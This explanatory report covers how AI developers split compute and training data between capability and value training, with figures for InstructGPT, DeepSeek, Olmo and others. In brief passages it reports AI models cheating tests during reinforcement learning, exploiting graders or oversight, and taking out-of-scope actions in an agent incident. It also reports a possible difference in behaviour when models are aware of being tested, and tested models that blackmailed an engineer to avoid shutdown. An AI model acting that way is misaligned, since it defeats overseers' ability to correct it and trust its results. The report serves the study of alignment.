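# How AI developers split compute and effort between capability and value training

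## What are capability training and value training, and which compute is being divided?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide computing power, staff and data between two aims. The first is to build models that can do more, such as write better code or work for longer without help. The second is to give models good values and safe behaviour, so that they tell the truth, refuse to assist with serious harm and accept correction from people. Work on both aims uses the same chips and often the same researchers, so expanding one can reduce what is available for the other.

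Capability training is meant to make a model able to do more. Value training is meant to shape what a model aims at and what it refuses. It is one part of safety research, which covers all work on making models aligned (disposed to do the right thing by human standards), understanding how they work inside, and monitoring what they do. A developer's safety share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety work.

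Much of the debate concerns compute, or computing power. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes progress in AI mainly to growing compute, and adds that better algorithms tend to appear where researchers have more of it. People measure compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), in GPU-hours (one hour's use of one AI chip) or by how much money it costs.

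### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that initially hold no knowledge. In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes enormous amounts of text and other data, cut into words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that came next more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct piece. The loss on a piece is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

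To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, so pretraining mainly serves capability. It also supplies the raw material for values, since the text contains honest and dishonest people, careful advice and cruel jokes. The network learns to continue all of it without acquiring a settled character of its own.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests paired with good answers, written by people or other models, and continues the same prediction training on them. This teaches the model to answer a question, whereas a model that has only been pretrained might continue with a list of further questions. Supervised fine-tuning can teach skills, through examples such as worked solutions to algebra problems, and values, through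 examples such as polite refusals to explain how to make a nerve agent. Developers can put both kinds of example in the same dataset and train on them with the same procedure.

The next step in the classic sequence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so if A scores two points higher than B, that probability is about 88 percent. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. The model learns what people like in an answer,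 which includes correctness and clarity as well as good conduct.

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and the principles behind them go unstated. Some developers therefore write the principles down in a document called a constitution or specification ("spec"). An AI grader judges how well the model's answer fits the document, and that judgement becomes the reward. This stage mainly trains values, but it also trains usefulness to the extent that the document describes what a helpful answer looks like.

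The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as solving mathematics problems with known solutions or writing programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, an automatic checker marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This teaches models to reason at length before answering and to notice their own errors. Pachocki says the first results that made OpenAI confident of scaling up such reasoning models came in mid-2023. This stage is meant to improve capability, but it can also affect values. A checker that looks only at the result gives full marks to a program that tricked the tests, so training can reinforce cheating.

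Developers sometimes combine or reorder these stages. For example, they now grade models against a specification during the reinforcement learning that teaches them to complete tasks.

### Goal alignment, value alignment and the blurred line

Pachocki distinguishes two common meanings of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has set for it. He includes in this the ability to work with people and understand their objectives, and adherence to an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Value alignment is more intrinsic and means that the model holds a set of high-level principles and generalises from them, so that it acts reasonably even when its objectives are unclear or contradictory, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile.

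If an AI agent is asked to raise a shop's online sales, goal alignment covers whether it works toward that goal, follows the shop owner's rules and ignores stray instructions on web pages. Value alignment covers whether it refrains from writing fake reviews when nobody thought to forbid them. Pachocki concedes that the boundary can be blurry, since anyone who truly cares about a goal has to infer the intent and values behind it. But when he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment.

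Counting all instruction-following as value training will produce a much larger figure than counting only training in principles that hold without instructions. Training in goal alignment makes a product more useful, so a developer would have commercial reasons to do it even with no interest in safety.

Pachocki sorts the practical methods of alignment training into two classes. The first rewards aligned behaviour during goal-oriented reinforcement learning. A grader, usually an AI, evaluates the model's actions against a preference model, a spec or a constitution. He calls this approach very effective in the average case and a core part of how developers make modern assistants. Its weakness is that it depends on which situations the training covered. For example, he cites an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against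 manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings.

The other class relies on what the model can generalise from its pretraining data. Developers may write datasets intended to induce aligned behaviour, or steer the model towards the part of its pretraining data in which well-behaved characters appear. The weakness of this approach, Pachocki argues, is that enough further training on very hard objectives can teach a model that thinks in generally aligned terms to reason in a motivated way and bend its aligned-seeming thoughts to fit the goal. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents with another developer's model were probably a case of this. If he is right, the amount of value training alone is a weak guide to the model's final values, because later capability training can undo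 part of it.

The two classes also differ in how easily their compute can be counted. A special dataset has a size, so a developer can in principle state how much compute went into training on it. The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to divide. In a simple version, the model makes one attempt at a task and receives the total reward R = R(task) + λ·R(spec), where λ is the weight given to the specification. Generating the attempt takes compute, and the same attempt earns both rewards. A developer could count the whole attempt as capability training and only the grading as value training, or split the attempt evenly between them, and neither choice would be wrong.

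RLHF is the standard example of a method that trains both capability and values. Human raters prefer answers that are true, relevant and well organised, and they also dislike insults, fabrications and dangerous advice. The reward model combines all of this into a single number, and no later step separates good conduct from usefulness. Pachocki calls RLHF key to the training of early AI assistants, and cites it as an example of how concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His other example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. This safety method became possible only because capability research had produced models that reason in writing. A developer can therefore describe much of its work as either safety or capability with some justification, so a published share depends on formal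 rules for sorting the work.

### Three budgets for one share

Even with a settled definition of safety work, its percentage of compute depends on which total is used. One possible total is the final training run, meaning all the compute used to train one released model, from pretraining to the end of post-training. A second is research compute, which adds experiments and models that the developer never released. The widest is all compute, which also includes running finished models for customers (inference).

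Final training runs accounted for a small share of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. The $5 billion combines $3 billion that press reports described as training with about $2 billion for research. About $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced, which is roughly 10 percent of the research and development total and 7 percent of all compute spending.

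Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the runs from outside OpenAI. For GPT-4.5 it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Round values within those ranges, such as 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about 173 million GPU-hours and $346 million, so this one model probably accounted for most of the total. The spending figures are also uncertain, because they come from reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The reports gave research compute as $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If OpenAI used three years, research would come to $3 billion and the final runs to about 8 percent of research compute. The final runs are a small part under either assumption.

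Final training runs also account for a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending in filings when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those sums with estimates for the companies' released models. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and 12.3 percent at Z.ai in the year to June 2025. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 percent. The rest of the spending at such companies goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas before the developer commits to them, and models that are never released.

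All these are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting time between runs. Final runs would therefore probably make up a larger share of research compute when measured in FLOP than when measured in dollars. A safety share can shift in the same way when a developer measures it in FLOP instead of dollars.

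The compute used in a final training run can fall even as total research compute rises. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5, including experiments, likely took more in total. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If both models had received the same amount of value training, it would have made up a larger share of the final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but a smaller share of research compute.

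Total compute has grown even faster at some developers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even one percent of Anthropic's current annual rate is about $400 million, nearly as much as it spent on compute in all of 2023.

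This widest budget is hard to define exactly. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run the developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and books the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including or excluding such compute changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25 percent. If the total grows by 25 percent, a safety share of 5 percent falls to 4 percent. The budget is even harder to define at Google and Meta, because the parent company's chips also run advertising systems and, in Google's case, serve outside cloud customers.

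The share of compute that goes to value training can depend heavily on which total is used. Suppose a developer uses 1 billion GPU-hours in a year, half to serve customers and half for research. The final run of its new model takes 50 million of the research GPU-hours, and 10 million of those go to value training. Those 10 million are 20% of the final run, 2% of research compute and 1% of all compute.

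| Total (invented figures) | Million GPU-hours | The same 10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 50 | 20% |
| Research compute | 500 | 2% |
| All compute | 1,000 | 1% |

The share of compute that goes to safety depends on which total is used, so a company spokesman could truthfully say 20 percent and a critic could truthfully say 1 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute during July 13–20, 2026. Comparing that figure with a share of a training run would mean little, because the totals are different.

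The choice of total also affects which work counts. Suppose the invented developer also spends 30 million GPU-hours on safety experiments outside the final run, such as tests of monitoring methods. The share of the run stays at 20 percent because these experiments aren't part of it, but the share of research compute rises to 8 percent and the share of all compute to 4 percent. If customers double their use of the model the following year and nothing else changes, the share of all compute drops to about 2.7 percent, even though the developer has cut no safety work.

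## How much of a model's training compute goes to values?

Developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to value training, but several have published how much goes to post-training, where most value training takes place. OpenAI's figure in 2022 was under 2 percent of pretraining compute. In 2025 and 2026, at least two developers said they had used about as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, or more. Most of that growth came from reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks, which is capability training. The post-training figure is therefore only an upper limit on value training, and for some recent models that limit is too high to be informative.

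### Post-training before reasoning models

The earliest detailed figures are for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying RLHF to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. For the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. The total, 64.9, is 1.8 percent of the pretraining compute. The paper calls the cost of alignment "modest" by comparison, even with data collection and experimental runs included.

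Nearly all of InstructGPT's post-training consisted of human demonstrations and human preferences, which makes it as close to value training as post-training has ever been. But the 1.8 percent figure still overstates the share of compute that went to values. About 57 percent of the training prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and the clearest gain was in usefulness. According to OpenAI, RLHF made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have. Conduct improved less. The models became somewhat more truthful, but they were no less biased than GPT-3, and they wrote less toxic text only when the prompt asked for respectful answers. Most of the compute went to what Pachocki calls goal alignment.

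Part of the 60 petaflop/s-days used for reinforcement learning was in effect more pretraining, because OpenAI mixed in ordinary next-word prediction so that the model would lose fewer of its existing skills. This loss of skills is known as an alignment tax.

Nearly three years later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) listed the GPU-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for each stage of training its V3 model. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Context extension, which trains the model to handle longer documents, took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Post-training thus used 0.19 percent as much compute as pretraining, about a tenth of InstructGPT's ratio.

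The ratio fell because pretraining grew. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the common rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times GPT-3's. If DeepSeek's chips had worked equally efficiently in both stages, its 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training would be about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the 5.6 × 10^21 used for InstructGPT's post-training. DeepSeek's true figure is probably somewhat lower, because reinforcement learning usually runs chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

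### The growth of reinforcement learning

Reasoning models increased the share of compute used for post-training. DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, on the same pretrained network as V3. It later reported that the additional training took about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, which is 5.5 percent of V3's pretraining and about 29 times V3's own post-training. About 101,000 of those hours went to R1-Zero, a preliminary model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a program could check. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training compute budget was more than 10 percent of its pretraining compute.

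xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went much further by its own account. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as having received about as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. It published no count of FLOP or GPU-hours to go with the claim, which it made at a product launch, so the comparison is best taken as an order of magnitude.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how long it took to train an openly developed 32-billion-parameter model. The long-context stage took about one day on 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine days and covered supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. If post-training never used more than 1,024 GPUs, it took at most about 221,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining accounted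 for most of the GPU-hours.

The same account explains why this stage took as long as nine days. The developers ran each step of post-training several times with different settings, because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work, especially for reinforcement learning. Testing intermediate versions also took more of the compute than it had earlier, since reasoning models write long answers. Neither use of compute is specific to value training. DeepSeek's 5,000 hours for V3 cover only the official training and exclude such trials, so the two developers' post-training figures measure different things.

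Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. Cursor had scaled up the reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base. Digital Applied, a marketing and technology agency, takes this as a sign that leading developers now use more compute for post-training than for pretraining. One coding model from a much smaller company is weak evidence for that. It is better evidence that the extra compute goes to capability, because Composer is built to write software.

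| Date | Model | Post-training | Pretraining | Post-training as a percentage of pretraining | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 64.9 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% | Its developer, OpenAI |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 H800 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours | 0.19% | DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 147,000 H800 GPU-hours | Same base as V3 | About 5.5% | DeepSeek |
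| July 2025 | Grok 4 | No amount published | No amount published | About 100% | xAI |
| Late 2025 | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | About 9 days elapsed | Majority of GPU-hours | Below 100% | Allen Institute for AI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No amount published | No amount published | Above 10% | DeepSeek |
| 2026 | Composer 1.5 | No amount published | No amount published | Above 100% | Cursor, according to Digital Applied |

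The percentages don't form a single trend because they come from different developers, measure different things and mix FLOP with chip time. DeepSeek's three models are the most comparable, and their ratio rose more than fiftyfold in a year.

According to Epoch AI, developers put their limited compute into post-training instead of larger pretraining runs because post-training was so small that multiplying it added little to total training compute but improved models a great deal. That growth becomes harder to sustain as post-training's share rises. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 10. Tripling post-training raises the total from 110 to 130, or by 18 percent. Once post-training also takes 100 units, tripling it doubles the total from 200 to 400. In 2025, Epoch AI therefore thought that the growth rates of the time could last little more than a year.

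It is unclear whether the ratio has kept rising since then. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, says OpenAI has solved the problems that had held back its pretraining. If OpenAI has since put more compute into pretraining, its ratio of post-training to pretraining compute may have levelled off or fallen.

### What the extra compute was for

The best public evidence on what post-training adds comes from comparing models that did about equally well in pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for its reasoning models o1 and o3 and for the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone.

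Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 support this. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the release, compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279 and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

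An OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one because the two sets of losses come from different data, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Neither problem much affects comparisons between models from the same company. Some of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from letting the model write more reasoning before it answers, but reinforcement learning taught it to use that reasoning well.

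These are capability gains, and the index has no component for honesty or refusal. Developers have a strong reason to keep pursuing them. Microsoft AI's report on a reasoning model, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a reinforcement learning method that sustains "long, log-linear performance improvement", and its headline results are in science, mathematics and coding. Log-linear means that the score rises by a fixed amount each time the compute doubles. Going from 1 to 2 percent of pretraining compute therefore produces the same gain as going from 50 to 100 percent, but takes a fiftieth of the additional compute. A developer who starts at 1 percent needs little compute for the first several doublings, and each one increases the post-training share without adding any value training.

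Pachocki gives another reason to expect the growth to favour capability. He says current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than ones that are hard to quantify. An automatic checker can mark millions of programs, but people or a grading model have to judge whether an answer was tactful or honest about its uncertainty.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer always spends 0.5 percent as much compute on value training as on pretraining. When post-training uses 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, value training is a quarter of post-training and 0.49 percent of the two stages combined. If the developer adds mathematics and code training until post-training equals pretraining, value training falls to 0.5 percent of post-training and 0.25 percent of the combined total. Someone who tracked only the ratio of post-training to pretraining would see a fiftyfold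 increase and miss that value training's share of the total had roughly halved.

### Why developers don't report the value part

Accounts of model training are organized by step. DeepSeek's table has one line for each stage, and the Allen Institute's account lists post-training by method. Neither divides compute by purpose, because engineers reserve chips for a whole reinforcement learning run, whatever mix of tasks it contains.

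Capability training and value training can be impossible to separate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a single stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. When one attempt is rewarded both for completing the task and for following the developer's specification, the share of compute that goes to values depends heavily on how the developer counts it.

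The share of a run's compute that counts as value training depends on how the developer attributes it, even though the model learns the same thing either way. By the usual approximations, generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the model, and training on that token takes about 6 more. A grading model that reads the attempt uses about 2 FLOP per token for each of its own parameters, so a grader half the size of the model in training adds about 1 FLOP per parameter of the larger model, for a total of 9 per token. If the developer attributes only the grading to value training, the value share is 1/9, or 11 percent. With a grader a tenth of the model's size, that share drops to about 2 percent. If the developer attributes the whole attempt, because it also taught the model to follow the specification, the value share is 100 percent.

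Secrecy is another obstacle. According to 机器之心, the leading developers treated even their pretraining loss as highly sensitive until late 2026, because it gives competitors an idea of how good a company's data and algorithms are. A breakdown of reinforcement learning by type of task would also reveal a lot about a company's methods.

The border between the stages can also move. Kaplan warns, in 机器之心's account, that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers to train smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, and perhaps to slip next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. InstructGPT's mixed training is an early example, though it was not meant to evade a limit. If developers did this on a large scale, the reported post-training share would jump even though the model was getting much the same training.

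### An upper bound for DeepSeek-V3

Without a published value share, an outsider can still work out how large it could be at most. DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient case because DeepSeek has published GPU-hours for every stage. The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. The 5,000 GPU-hours cover all post-training of the released model. DeepSeek excludes earlier research and trial runs, so the bound applies to the final training run and not to research compute.
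2. All 5,000 hours count as value training, including any that went to mathematics or code. This is far too generous, as an upper bound should be.
3. None of the pretraining or context extension counts as value training.
4. Compute that other models used to write or grade V3's training examples is either part of the 5,000 hours or doesn't count. DeepSeek's table has no separate line for it.

Post-training took 5,000 of the full run's 2,788,000 GPU-hours, so value training was at most 0.18 percent of the total. DeepSeek rounded to the nearest thousand hours, so this limit could be as high as 0.20 percent. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, value training cost at most about $10,000 out of $5.576 million. If only a tenth of post-training concerned values (an invented figure), the share would be 0.018 percent, or $1,000.

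The third assumption is the weakest. DeepSeek says that pretraining on a trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so the 5,000 GPU-hours used for post-training would cover about 28 billion tokens, or one in every 530 tokens of the pretraining data. If DeepSeek had chosen that share of the data to shape the model's values, pretraining would have included as much value training as all of post-training, and the upper bound would double. Pachocki's second class of alignment methods includes datasets chosen for this purpose, so a bound based only on post-training can miss a large part of the value training done by developers who use such datasets in pretraining.

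Ordinary pretraining may also make value training work better. 机器之心 reports on Anthropic's automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. The audits score misaligned behaviour, so lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan interprets this as a smarter base model generalising better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Four models is also a very small sample. If the effect is real, though, some pretraining compute improves a model's values even though it wouldn't normally count as value training.

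The same method gives a looser upper bound for DeepSeek-R1. Its additional training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which brings the total to 2,930,000 when V3's pretraining and context extension are included. Value training was therefore at most 5 percent of the compute. DeepSeek reports that 101,000 of the additional hours went to R1-Zero, for reinforcement learning with automatic checks of answers and format. Excluding those hours lowers the bound to about 1.6 percent.

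This method can't give an upper limit for V3.2, because DeepSeek says only that the post-training budget was more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. If it had been exactly 10 percent, post-training would have been 9.1 percent of the two stages together, and value training at most that. For Grok 4, if xAI's claim that the two stages used equal amounts of compute is accurate, the upper limit is 50 percent, which is not an estimate of how much of the training concerned values. A useful limit for such models would require the developer to say how much of its reinforcement learning used only automatic checks of answers.

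### Alignment training inside reinforcement learning runs

Value training could have grown along with reinforcement learning if developers had built it into the same runs. OpenAI says it has been doing more of this. In August 2026, after the incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, the company announced changes to its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI now applies its core alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning runs on its most capable models.

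According to the announcement, OpenAI is improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across different tasks and environments. It trains models to be more honest about what they have done, what they can do and where their limits are. It also trains them not to exploit weaknesses in rewards, graders, tools or oversight. It has increased coverage of behaviour that could cause harm when a model interacts with outside systems, including behaviour like that of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

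OpenAI gave no compute figure for any of this. "More stages" implies that some stages previously went without these techniques, but the announcement doesn't identify them or give the current weight of the alignment reward relative to the task reward. That weight could matter more than the compute. A developer can change what the model learns by raising the weight on the specification in an existing run, without using more compute. It could also use a lot of compute on an alignment grader but give the grader's scores so little weight that they hardly affect the model.

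The only percentage in the announcement is for monitoring overhead, the extra compute used to check what models do, which doesn't count as value training. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested models at smaller scale. Such a hold can temporarily raise the share of compute that goes to value training, even if the amount stays the same, because it reduces capability training.

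Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited advances that OpenAI had been working on for a long time. He didn't say whether those advances took more compute. Most of the improvement may have come from better methods, in which case the share of compute spent on value training would be a poor measure of progress on alignment.

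Anthropic's experience suggests that some of the most useful work on a model's values takes very little compute. According to 机器之心, the company operates thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of awarding points. Kaplan says that a reward design mistake in even one environment can strengthen misaligned behaviour and score-chasing, and he links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments. Repairing an environment before training starts might take an engineer a day and almost no chip time, so it would improve the model's values without changing the share of compute that goes to them.

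### How large are the runs themselves?

According to 机器之心, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP of total training compute, and in many cases much less. Outsiders had tended to assume more. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier AI, use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for their obligations.

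The figure appears to include post-training and reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed this on X. This is a second-hand account of a short post, and it leaves open how Anthropic counts the compute used to generate attempts and grade them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions among the largest models. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26.

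Anthropic had expected its runs to grow faster than this. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, wrote in a note that Anthropic contacted him after he published an article on Claude 3.7 (reproduced in Willison, March 2025). The company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it.

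Anthropic has not said how the total divides between pretraining and post-training, or between capability and values. A run at the limit of 10^26 FLOP would use about 320 times the compute of GPT-3's pretraining. If a Claude model used half of that, and 1 percent of its run went to value training (both figures are invented), the value training would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 and about 90 times what it used for InstructGPT's post-training.

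## How much data does value training use, and does more of it help?

Developers that publish their post-training data usually label the examples by purpose, so outsiders can count the safety examples even when they can't tell how much compute went to safety training. In the open datasets with the clearest labels, safety examples make up about 4 to 15 percent of the data at the training stages that include them. The share has fallen as developers added mathematics, code and tool use. More safety data sometimes helps, but the content of the data matters more than the amount. In experiments at Anthropic, 3 million tokens of one dataset improved a model's behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of another.

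### Safety examples in published datasets

When Meta developed Llama 2 in 2023, it tested how much safety data to use in RLHF. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 samples, or 10 percent of the total. The model handled risky requests better as the safety data grew, and its average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

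*Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on models built from Meta's Llama 3.1, lists 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, of which 110,983, or 11.8 percent, were safety examples. These came from three collections. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not comply with, while WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain harmful requests, some phrased to get past a model's defences.

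A year later the institute used almost the same number of safety examples, from the same three collections, to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct. But the whole dataset had more than doubled, so the safety share fell to 5.1 percent. The additions included about 228,000 examples of tool use and 311,000 of reasoning with checkable answers. The safety share was even lower for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers.

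| Model and report | Training stage | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (*Tulu 3*) | Supervised fine-tuning | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3 | Preference training | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (*Olmo 3*) | Supervised fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Preference training | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Reinforcement learning | No safety category | 171,950 | – |
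| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think | Preference training | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think | Reinforcement learning | No safety category | 104,869 | – |

The reinforcement learning data covers mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat. Some safety prompts may remain in the chat portion, since part of it comes from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.

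Reports from 2026 vary more. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, puts safety at 0.08 billion tokens, or 0.14 percent of fine-tuning tokens. Safety's share of tokens can be far smaller than its share of examples, because worked solutions to hard problems are long. If safety made up 4 percent of examples at 500 tokens each, and the other examples averaged 10,000 tokens, safety would be only 0.2 percent of the tokens. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese-language models, lists no safety category for fine-tuning its Instruct models, but it labels 8,275 of their 28,437 preference pairs (29 percent) as harmful.

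Most of this data teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that Olmo 3's safety examples deal mainly with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text, and much less with models that deceive their overseers or seek power. The share that serves what Pachocki calls value alignment is therefore probably smaller than the percentages in the table.

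### What closed developers disclose

Anthropic publishes a constitution that it wants its Claude models to follow, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns it into training data. For one dataset, a Claude model took a section of the constitution and wrote a request from a user who needed advice on a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The model improved the request and drafted an answer. Then it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

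Developers of closed models publish the principles behind their value training and sometimes the methods, but not how much data they use for released models. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied its new techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. They give token counts for their experiments, but not for the data used to train any released model. OpenAI publishes its specification, the Model Spec, but Pachocki's account of the company's alignment training includes no counts of examples or tokens.

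### Training on reasons

Anthropic changed its methods after its models failed a set of tests. Its 2025 *Agentic misalignment* described fictional scenarios that left AI models no ethical way to reach their goals. Models often chose harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. The scenarios were deliberately artificial, and Anthropic noted that the models preferred ethical options when they had any.

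Kutasov and colleagues attribute the test failures to a gap in what the safety training covered. Nearly all of the harmlessness training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the failed tests it was acting as an agent that could read and send email. More conversations without tools might not have closed that gap.

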